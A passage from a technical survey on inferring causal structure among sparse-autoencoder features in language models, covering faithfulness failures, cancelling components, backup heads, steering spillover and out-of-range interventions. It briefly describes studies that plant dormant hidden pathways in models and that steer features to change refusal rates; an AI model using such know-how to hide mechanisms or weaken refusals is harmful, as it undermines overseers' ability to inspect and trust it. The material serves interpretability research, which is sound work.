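Where faithfulness fails, a shortlist based on the graph can omit a good target. The failure is more serious if an engineer chooses to steer X because the graph has no line between X and Y, assuming this means Y won't be affected. Y may change anyway.

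### Two cancellations

Suppose that X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through B:

B = X + e₁

Y = X − B + e₂

where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = e₂ − e₁. X has dropped out, so X and Y have a correlation of zero. Their partial correlation given B is 1/√3, or 0.58, because for a fixed B a higher X means a higher Y. The dependence graph therefore joins X and Y, although a correlation screen would discard the pair.

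The screen's mistake does little harm in this case. When the engineer changes X, B changes with it and Y stays at e₂ − e₁, so X is useless as a target on its own. X is useful only if the engineer also holds B fixed, in which case raising X by one raises Y by one. B is a good target on its own, since raising it by one lowers Y by one, and the screen keeps it because its correlation with Y is −0.5.

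Now suppose that X raises Y and that both raise a later variable C:

Y = X + e₁

C = X + Y + e₂

Raising X by one raises Y by one, and the two have a correlation of 0.71, but their partial correlation given C is exactly 0. The direct effect creates a positive association between X and Y, and controlling for their common effect C adds an equally strong negative association that cancels it. The dependence graph therefore has the lines X–C and C–Y but no line between X and Y. If X, Y and C are features of layers 5, 10 and 15, an engineer would find no reason in the graph to try changing Y through X, even though this works.

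Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the general formula. In a linear model whose noise terms all have variance 1, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix for X and Y is

K_XY = Σ a_XC a_YC − a_XY

where a_XY is the direct effect of X on Y and the sum runs over every variable C that both of them affect. Two features in an early layer can share thousands of later effects, so the sum can be large even when each term is small. A hundred later features with coefficients of 0.1 cancel a direct effect of 1 just as completely as the single C does. With two variables like C instead of one, the partial correlation of X and Y becomes −0.29, and the graph has a line with the wrong sign.

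Controlling only for earlier layers avoids this kind of cancellation, which is one reason a known layer order can replace the faithfulness assumption. The algorithm in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) provides some of the same protection without requiring the layer order. After identifying a variable as downstream, it leaves that variable out of certain later tests, and in the paper's example this is enough to recover the correct equivalence class. No recorded activation comes after the model's final output, so cancellation is mainly a risk when choosing targets for their effect on another feature.

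### The measure-zero argument

The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. In the example with C, the direct effect has to equal the product of the other two coefficients. Among all possible triples of coefficients, those that satisfy this equation form a surface inside a cube, and a surface has no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that the same holds for every linear Gaussian model. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1995, proved it for discrete variables. The proof has three steps:

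1. Any independence that does not follow from the graph requires the parameters to satisfy a polynomial equation, and some parameter values violate that equation.
2. The solutions of such an equation have measure zero, which means that parameters drawn from any smooth distribution satisfy it with probability zero.
3. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, and finitely many sets of measure zero still add up to measure zero.

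Boeken and colleagues extended the result to much broader classes of distributions. They showed that every unfaithful distribution has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it, and that a faithful distribution stays faithful if the change to it is small enough.

The argument assumes that something like a random draw sets the parameters. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares this to arguing that nobody will ever encounter a rational number. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people don't find numbers by drawing them at random. Andersen expects cancellation in systems that survive by keeping something constant. Some sea slugs live in estuaries where salinity varies widely, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells keep their internal ion balance nearly constant. Slugs with less well-matched pumps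 presumably died out. External salinity affects the cells in several ways, but over the range of salinity the slugs normally encounter, it is statistically independent of the internal balance.

Training also selects parameters that improve the network's predictions. It doesn't reward cancellation itself, but a network may predict better if one component counteracts another, and some components do this. Designers also build cancellation into the architecture. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block, so a component that only doubled the vector would have almost no effect on the next block's input. The measure-zero theorems are therefore weak evidence about trained networks.

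### Near-cancellation

Even when parameters are drawn at random, a partial correlation of 0.001 is practically indistinguishable from zero with 200 samples. Meek suspected that such near violations of faithfulness were a more interesting problem for learning from data than exact ones. Strong faithfulness rules them out by assuming that every partial correlation exceeds some threshold t in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. With n samples, t has to be at least about 1/√n.

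Uhler and colleagues measured how often strong faithfulness fails. For each setting, they generated 10,000 random causal graphs, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and computed all the partial correlations. With ten variables and an average of two neighbors each, nearly 100% of the models violated strong faithfulness at t = 0.1, about 90% at t = 0.01 and about 70% at t = 0.001. Violations were more common in graphs that were denser or had more variables.

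The share of violations also depends on the shape of the graph. For a tree with p variables, it is provably at least 1 − (1 − t)^(p−1). With t = 0.01, that is 9% for ten variables and 90% for 227, the number of features in the most stable part of the Gemma 2 27B graph. For a graph in which one variable feeds into several others that all feed into a last one, which is much more like the layers of a network, the bound exceeds 99.9% with ten variables and the same t. Violations become much rarer in trees if every coefficient is large, but requiring coefficients of at least 0.75 made hardly any difference in the layered graph, because large effects can cancel each other as easily as small ones.

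These figures overstate the problem for a dependence graph. Ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations, counting every pair and every set of controls, and a single near-zero value among them counts as a violation. The dependence graph uses only 45 of them, one for each pair with all the other variables held fixed. The PC algorithm is much more vulnerable to these violations because it searches through many sets of controls.

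Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, asked whether the same problem limits methods that learn causal graphs with neural networks. They simulated data from random graphs, using a small, randomly initialized neural network to compute each variable from its causes. Because the relationships were nonlinear, they measured dependence with rank correlations. For each dataset, they estimated the threshold that best distinguished between pairs that the graph makes independent and all other pairs. A low threshold means that some real dependences are hard to distinguish from independence. Even in sparse graphs with six variables, only about half of the models were strongly faithful at t = 0.03, and about 20% at t = 0.1.

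They then removed as many other sources of error as they could. For 90 datasets with five variables each, they trained a separate network for each variable with each possible set of causes, and scored all the possible graphs. This recovered the correct equivalence class for 6 of the datasets using 80 samples, 26 using 250, 34 using 2,500 and 35 using 8,000. Datasets solved with 20 samples had estimated thresholds of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 all had estimated thresholds below 0.05. With 8,000 samples, the results still had an average of almost two wrong edges out of about eight.

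Four published methods did no better on larger graphs. The table gives their F1 scores, each averaged over 30 graphs. F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
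| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Across 90 datasets with ten variables, the rank correlation between the estimated threshold and the methods' average number of errors was −0.46. Olko and colleagues conclude that near-violations of faithfulness are a bottleneck for this whole approach. The evidence is suggestive, but denser graphs have lower thresholds and may also be harder for other reasons, which the correlation doesn't rule out. The threshold estimates are also noisy. In a separate check, the estimates for the hardest datasets varied between samples by about 70% of their own size. Still, an engineer who learns a causal graph over thousands of features should expect many errors even if every other assumption holds.

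A graph built from partial correlations needs more than faithfulness, because a real dependence must also appear as a nonzero partial correlation. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) calls this covariance-faithfulness and notes that it is as untestable as faithfulness and can often fail. SAE features probably violate it, or come close, routinely. Two rare features that never fire on the same token are dependent, but their correlation in the earlier example was only −0.001. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) covers another case, in which features that affect the behavior only in combination can each look independent of it when tested alone.

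### Activations that the input determines

The measure-zero theorems assume that parameters vary over a continuous range and that each variable retains some randomness. A network's activations have no randomness left once the prompt is fixed. In a chain X→Y→Z where Y is a function of X, knowing X makes Y a constant, which is independent of everything, so Y and Z are independent given X. X and Z are also independent given Y, as in any chain. As *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains, the PC algorithm therefore removes both edges to Z and leaves it unconnected, even though X and Y both affect it.

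In a language model, X could be the complete state of layer 5 and Y any feature of layer 10. The loss of variation that makes it hard to control for the full earlier state then also affects independence tests. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) gives deterministic variables as a common reason that faithfulness fails in practice despite the theorems.

In 1990, Geiger and colleagues extended d-separation to a criterion called D-separation (with a capital D), which accounts for some of the extra independences that known deterministic relations create. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes several other approaches. One removes deterministic variables from the graph, which in a neural network would remove every variable. Another, by Lemeire and colleagues, adds tests to the PC algorithm for cases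 where two variables carry the same information about a third. With these methods, the engineer can at least see that the data aren't enough to choose between two candidates.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai et al., 2024) reports that methods that score whole graphs can handle deterministic relations if the search is exact. Exact search takes a lot of computation, because five variables allow 29,281 directed graphs without cycles and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. The paper's method, DGES, saves time by searching exactly only among the deterministically related variables and their neighbors. That helps when only a few variables are deterministic, but in a neural network the exact search could still include nearly every variable. Adding random noise to the activations, as in the earlier check for hidden causes, is more practical because it removes the determinism.

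### Near-duplicate features

Duplicate features are a milder form of the same problem and a more common one in practice. Suppose that a feature F raises a behavior R, and that the SAE has a second feature, F′, that nearly copies F:

F′ = F + d

R = F + e

Let F and e have variance 1 and d have variance 0.01, so F and F′ have a correlation of 0.995. F has a correlation of 0.71 with R, but its partial correlation with R given F′ is only 0.10, because F barely varies once F′ is fixed. F′ has a partial correlation of zero with R given F. If the copy were exact, the covariance matrix would have no inverse and the partial correlations would be undefined.

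Nodewise LASSO can lose the line altogether. With all variables rescaled to variance 1 and the earlier penalty of λ = 0.2, even unlimited data give these lists of neighbors:

- The regression for R selects F.
- The regression for F selects only F′, which predicts F so well that R has nothing worth its penalty to add.
- The regression for F′ selects only F.

Under the AND rule, the graph joins F to F′ and leaves R with no lines. The OR rule would keep the line between F and R. *Preliminary results on building graphs from saes* used the AND rule. If its variables had included a behavior, the graph might have shown no connection between that behavior and any feature with a near-duplicate. Resampling wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the line would be missing from nearly every repeat.

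The remedy is to merge duplicates before estimating the graph. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) addresses a similar problem in climate data, where measurements at neighboring points are almost identical, by treating a group of them as a single vector-valued variable. Faithfulness can then hold between groups even though it fails within them. An engineer could similarly group SAE features whose activations correlate above, say, 0.95 and ablate each group as a unit. The graph would no longer show which member of a group matters, but the recordings contained little evidence about that.

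### Components that suppress what others write

Each attention head in an attention block attends to tokens independently and adds its own output to the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the token the model is predicting. A component that promotes a token therefore affects that token's score through two paths. It raises the score directly, and it lowers the score indirectly by causing the head to suppress the token. This is the first cancellation example, with the head as B.

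Partial suppression can also hide an effect. If the coefficient of B in that example is −0.7 instead of −1, X has a total effect of 0.3 on Y. Its correlation with Y is 0.24, compared with 0.71 if B had no influence on Y. A correlation of 0.24 is about half of what a lone predictor needed to survive the LASSO penalty in the earlier example with 200 samples, so LASSO would drop X. The partial correlation between X and Y given B is still 0.58, so an engineer who has recorded B and skips the correlation screen could recover the line between X and Y.

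In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for this kind of opposition in four instruction-tuned models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether factual statements were true, and each true statement was paired with a false one worded the same except for one attribute. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

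They then moved the core's activity in steps between its value on a statement and its value on the partner statement. They call each step a dose, with +1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. At each dose they measured how much various later components contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions followed straight lines:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The constant "own" is the part of a component's effect that doesn't depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ works against the core and is called a counterweight. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

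Such opposition seems common in these models, which supports Andersen's doubts about treating parameters as random draws. But the researchers selected components whose output directions promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. The cancellation was also far from complete. The core still accounted for more than half of the verdict, and an effect that large should leave a visible correlation. A graph is likely to miss weaker effects that face proportionally strong opposition.

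The weights can help somewhat in finding counterweights. Later components tended to have a larger γ when the direction they read more closely matched the core's output direction, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An engineer could exempt closely matched pairs from correlation screening.

### Backup components

Some components correlate strongly with a behavior but have almost no effect when ablated, because other components take over their role. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from cancellation, where a real effect does not show up in the recordings.

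A small example shows how this can happen. A signal S reaches a primary component P and a backup Q, which fills in whatever P leaves out:

P = S

Q = S − P

R = P + Q

In every recording, Q is zero and R equals P, so P and R have a correlation of 1. If the engineer sets P to zero, Q becomes S and R doesn't change. Ablating Q alone also does nothing. Only ablating both reveals that the behavior depends on them.

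In the best-known case of self-repair, GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) identified three heads that copy the correct name to the output, along with eight backup heads. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair more systematically and concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

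*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the GPT-2 circuit. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three primary heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Their method for finding backups compares two ablations of each candidate u, where S now stands for the set of primary heads:

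score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

They ranked the 141 other heads by this score and checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 67% for the best gradient-based method applied to the intact model. As a control, they removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the behavior. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, so the method depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model. An engineer needs to know the primary components before using the method, but a dependence graph might identify them.

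A graph can't identify a backup component, at least in the extreme case where the backup is perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activations, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Two components with identical activations also have identical correlations with everything else, so no graph estimated from ordinary recordings could tell them apart.

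Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups are dormant. They argue that a counterweight opposes the core all the time, and that ablating the core only releases this opposition. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in the GPT-2 circuit, seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. If this holds generally, backups have measurable effects in the intact model, and an engineer could look for these effects before ablating anything. Single ablation performed poorly in Gong and colleagues' test, which suggests that the effects are at least hard to distinguish from those of other heads.

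A weak effect from a single ablation is not a good reason to drop a target that has a strong edge to the behavior. A hidden common cause could explain the correlation, or a second component could be compensating for the ablated one. To tell these apart, the engineer can keep the target ablated and retest the other candidates, which takes one more run per candidate and prompt.

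## Whether one feature can be changed on its own

The formula for intervening on a causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that setting X replaces the mechanism that normally determines X and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *A Tutorial On Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2009) gives the example of a randomized experiment, in which a randomizing device replaces whatever would otherwise have set the variable. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the drug still acts on patients as it would have if a doctor had chosen them.

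An engineer can easily change a single neuron on its own, because the code computes each neuron separately and later layers use whatever value they receive. SAE features are harder to isolate because they are not variables in the model. An engineer can change a feature's activity only by changing the residual stream, which also determines every other feature of the layer.

### Setting a summary variable

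Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, studied what happens when someone sets a variable that is a function of other variables. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The shares below follow from their made-up probabilities.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
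|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

A study that recorded only total cholesterol would find a risk of 0.61 among people with medium levels, compared with 0.48 in the whole population. But a drug can only bring the total to medium by changing HDL and LDL, and the resulting risk is 0.1 if people end up with high HDL and 0.8 if they end up with high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial of one drug would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would measure only that drug's risk, and another drug could have the opposite effect.

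The ambiguity doesn't matter if the outcome depends only on the total. In a variant of the example, the risk at medium cholesterol is 0.3 whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Every way of reaching medium cholesterol then leads to the same risk, so the recorded risk is the correct prediction.

An SAE feature is a summary variable too. Its activity depends on the stream h only through the score w·h + b, where w is its encoder direction, so adding any vector v with w·v = 1 to h raises the score by 1. Suppose a feature's score is h₁ + h₂ and the strength of a later behavior is h₁ − h₂. Adding 2 to either h₁ or h₂ raises the score by 2, but the change to h₁ raises the behavior's strength by 2 and the change to h₂ lowers it by 2.

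By convention, engineers usually add the feature's decoder direction. That makes the experiment well defined, but the graph's prediction can still be wrong, because adding this direction may not resemble any of the ways ordinary text raises the feature. The correlations behind the graph reflect a mixture of those ways, just as the risk of 0.61 reflects the mixture of people with medium cholesterol.

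### Spillover into other features

The decoder direction also changes the scores of other features. Let w_j be row j of the encoder matrix, so that feature j has the score s_j = w_j·h + b_j. Adding αd_i to the stream, where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, gives

new s_j = w_j·(h + αd_i) + b_j = s_j + α(w_j·d_i)

Adding α times feature i's decoder direction, d_i, to the activations changes feature j's score by α times the inner product of d_i and feature j's encoder row, w_j. Ablation is the case where α equals the reference value minus feature i's current activity. The score stays the same only if w_j and d_i are perpendicular. A space with 2,500 dimensions has at most 2,500 mutually perpendicular directions, so some features in an SAE with 131,072 of them must overlap.

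Most of these overlaps are small. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.02, and most inactive features have scores far enough below their thresholds to stay off. As the edit strength α grows, more features cross their thresholds, so the number of affected features can rise sharply.

The SAE is not part of the model, so a change in feature j's score matters to the model's behavior only if later layers respond to the same direction. The change always matters to the graph, because the graph's variables are these SAE scores. The graph has no arrows between features of the same layer at the same token, yet steering one feature changes the scores of others. This violates the premise that the engineer can change F without changing anything that F does not affect.

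An engineer can prevent spillover into selected features by choosing an edit v with w_i·v = 1 and w_j·v = 0 for each selected feature j. The edit must be larger when the features are similar. If w_i and w_j have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the smallest such edit has length 1/√(1 − c²), or 2.3 when c is 0.9. This edit points in a different direction from d_i, so it may affect the behavior differently.

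In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether features with crowded decoder directions take less strength to steer. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbors. They selected features that were more active on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text and whose decoder directions changed the model's output. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. The table leaves out features that never reached this threshold.

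| Model and layer | Features | Rank correlation of crowding with strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0.01 |

Crowded features usually needed less steering strength, although the relationship disappeared in Qwen and in a deeper layer of Gemma-2-2B. The likely reason is that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbors. In one condition, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. Some of the effect that an engineer credits to one feature may therefore come from its neighbors.

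Crowding is useful for deciding which features to try at low strength, but not for predicting the strength needed, because regressions on the geometric measures explained almost none of its variation. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal, and their keyword classifier caught just 57.5% of refusals in a check. They did not measure side effects, so it is still unknown whether crowded features cause more of them.

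They also tried predicting the strength from correlations between features' activities, which are closer to what a dependence graph contains. The correlations were not reliably related to the strength needed. The test was weak, since 59 of the 75 features in one condition never activated on the 99 prompts used to compute the correlations. A graph estimated from a large corpus might do better, but in this study the weights predicted the strength better and required no recordings of activations.

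### Features that depend on the dictionary

What counts as one feature depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. An engineer using the small SAE can ablate "blue" and leave "square" alone, but ablating "blue square" in the larger one removes both.

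Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smallest SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smallest SAE had missed some information. To see whether features in a large SAE were compounds, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany, so steering with the Einstein direction would add some of each.

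These decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives the correct list of features and recommend trying several sizes for a given task.

Absorption can also leave gaps in a feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction is about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but its activity is about five times as high, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component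 from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect largely vanished.

An engineer who ablated the general feature to remove knowledge of the letter S would therefore not affect "short". Ablating the specific feature would remove the first letter along with whatever else the model represents about the word. Chanin and colleagues found such absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They distinguish it from ordinary feature splitting, such as separate features for uppercase and lowercase L. Splitting is easier to handle because an engineer can find both features and ablate them together.

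Absorption becomes more common as SAEs get wider, but SAEs with too few features mix correlated concepts into one direction. *Feature Hedging* shows that this happens because partially reconstructing both concepts gives less error than perfectly reconstructing one. In a simulation, the SAE had a single feature for two concepts, and the second concept occurred only with the first, in a fifth of cases. The learned direction was about a quarter as closely aligned with the second concept as with the first. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, it learned the first one correctly.

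Correlations in the SAE's training text can therefore become part of the direction that an engineer adds to the stream. Steering toward the first concept then also pushes toward the second, even if the model represents them separately. *Feature Hedging* tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and found much less mixing in the wide ones, but still some in every SAE. Since widening an SAE tends to increase absorption, no width avoids both problems.

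### Different strengths and combinations

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried a range of strengths and also steered several features at once. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". It was steered while the model answered questions about itself, with 96 answers at each strength. For scale, the residual stream vectors had an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts.

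| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Diversity of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Lowering the feature reduced disclaimers, as its label suggests, but so did raising it. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Part of this change was the text breaking down, as only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering.

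The result was clearer in Gemma. Lowering a feature with a similar label to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of 36 answers. All 36 answers used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% before, and the vocabulary was 98% as diverse as without steering. Raising the feature to +200 left the disclaimer rate at 97.2%, probably in part because the rate had little room to rise. A linear coefficient predicts equal and opposite changes for equal steps up and down, so it could not describe this feature's effect.

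It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a preset rule to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, and the one candidate it found produced repetitive nonsense. They think the test had little chance of finding a coherent switch because Qwen's text breaks down at the steering strengths needed to change its style.

They also tested three Qwen features, labeled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", whose decoder directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.24). Suppressing any one at −500 left answers to unrelated requests intact. With all three suppressed at −500, some recipes and repair instructions kept their format but had invented codes in place of content. One tomato soup recipe gave its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

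Suppressing three features is a larger edit than suppressing one, so size alone might explain the damage. As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added random directions scaled to distort the stream about equally. In Qwen, both kinds of edit made the stream 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. The table shows the number of completions with invented codes for Qwen, and the number that were very short or stuck in a loop for Gemma. In the Gemma experiment, they raised three features instead of suppressing them.

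| Model and edit | Damaged completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, the three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8–18.7% |
| Qwen, "philosophy-of-mind" alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2–6.0% |
| Qwen, 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.11–0.54% |
| Qwen, five unrelated sets of three features | 0 of 360 (0%) | 0–1.1% |
| Gemma, three features together | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 42.2–72.9% |
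| Gemma, five random directions | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0.5–5.9% |

The features did far more of this kind of damage than random directions of equal size, so the size of the distortion doesn't determine the damage. The unrelated sets of three produced no invented codes, but between 8% and 54% of their completions were very short or stuck in a loop.

There is less evidence that the three features are necessary only in combination. In Qwen, the interval for all three overlaps slightly with the interval for a single feature at matched distortion. In Llama, suppressing three features damaged 5 of 24 completions, while suppressing one with the same total force damaged 3 of 24, so greater force could explain the difference. Random directions of that size damaged none of 120 completions.

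If the joint effect is real, testing features one at a time would miss it, as with self-repair. If each feature has no effect alone, a linear model predicts that changing all three will have no effect either. An engineer who plans to use several edits together should therefore test them together first, even if each edit seemed safe when tested alone.

### Outside the recorded range

A graph fitted to ordinary activations describes how variables change together only over the values that ordinary text produces. Suppose that X stays between 0 and 5 in the recordings and that Y = max(0, X − 10). Y is then zero in every recording, so the graph has no edge between X and Y, but steering X to 20 raises Y to 10. If instead Y = min(X, 5), the recordings show a slope of 1. Extending that slope to X = 20 would predict that Y reaches 20, but Y would stay at 5. More recordings of the same kind would not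 correct either mistake.

Interventions often push feature values outside their ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. They also prove that an edit can produce an unnatural activation even when each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose that natural activations fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk because it lies 1.41r from the center. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues measured the effect of three common methods on language models' activations, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and all three shifted activations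 away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later computation. If v is the unnatural part of the edit and the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing changes downstream. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious when it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The edit may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that is not part of the model's normal behavior.

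*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could become active when an edit pushed later layers outside their usual range. Like dormant backups, they would not appear in a dependence graph estimated from those prompts. Liu and Chen then ran 1.4 million interventions and turned the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

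Two common distance measures did not show that edits using a hidden pathway were further from natural activations than other successful edits. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such edits, where 0.5 is guessing, so edits that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations. The best score for either measure on any task was 0.62.

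The planted pathways show that interventions can go wrong, but they don't show how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units outside their usual range, although this check can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change verb agreement without using the directions that normally carry that information, and about 30% of its successes at the final token depended on later units outside their usual range. Interventions found by optimization therefore need more scrutiny than simple ones.

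### Smaller and more natural edits

One reply is that engineers can keep their edits small or, as in resample ablation, use only values that occur naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a curved surface that represents their natural variation, rather than in a straight line as ordinary steering does.

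Engineers can also measure how far an edit moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the shifts caused by steering, patching and added noise with the natural variation in activations across 3,000 trials. The shifts were similar in size at two neighboring token positions, but their effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. This is good evidence that the edits did more than disrupt the model generally, though Liu and Chen's results suggest that small shifts alone would not have shown this.

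These methods reduce the problem, but an engineer who stays within the natural range must often give up changing one feature on its own. Suppose that two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.995, like the near-duplicates in the earlier example. With one held fixed, the other has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so changing it alone by 1 is a shift of about ten standard deviations. A natural edit of that size would have to change both features.

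Small edits also have small effects. If an edit half as strong has half the effect, detecting that effect amid the random variation in generated text takes about four times as many samples. The effect of a small edit may be a poor predictor of the effect of a stronger one. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, the change in refusals at strength 1 had a rank correlation of only −0.34 with the strength needed for a 10-point increase, a weaker relationship than crowding had.

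A dependence graph also has less to offer when edits are small, because that is where gradient estimates are most accurate.

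## Targets chosen from observational data that worked under intervention

A target can work even if the assumptions used to select it are false. In three studies from 2026, researchers chose SAE features from recorded activations, intervened on them and produced much of the change they wanted. One of the methods, CircuitLasso, uses regressions that control for other features, while the other two use plain correlation.

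### CircuitLasso

CircuitLasso fits a LASSO regression for each recorded activation, using the activations computed before it as predictors. Yin and colleagues take the order from the network's architecture, with earlier layers first and attention before the MLP within a layer. An edge means that an earlier activation helps predict a later one after the regression accounts for the other earlier activations.

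They checked the edges on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They compared their method with EAP and EAP-ig, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. EAP-ig averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. The structural error in the table is the number of edges a method missed plus the number it wrongly added. The structural error covers 17 tasks, while the breakdown covers only the 16 synthetic ones.

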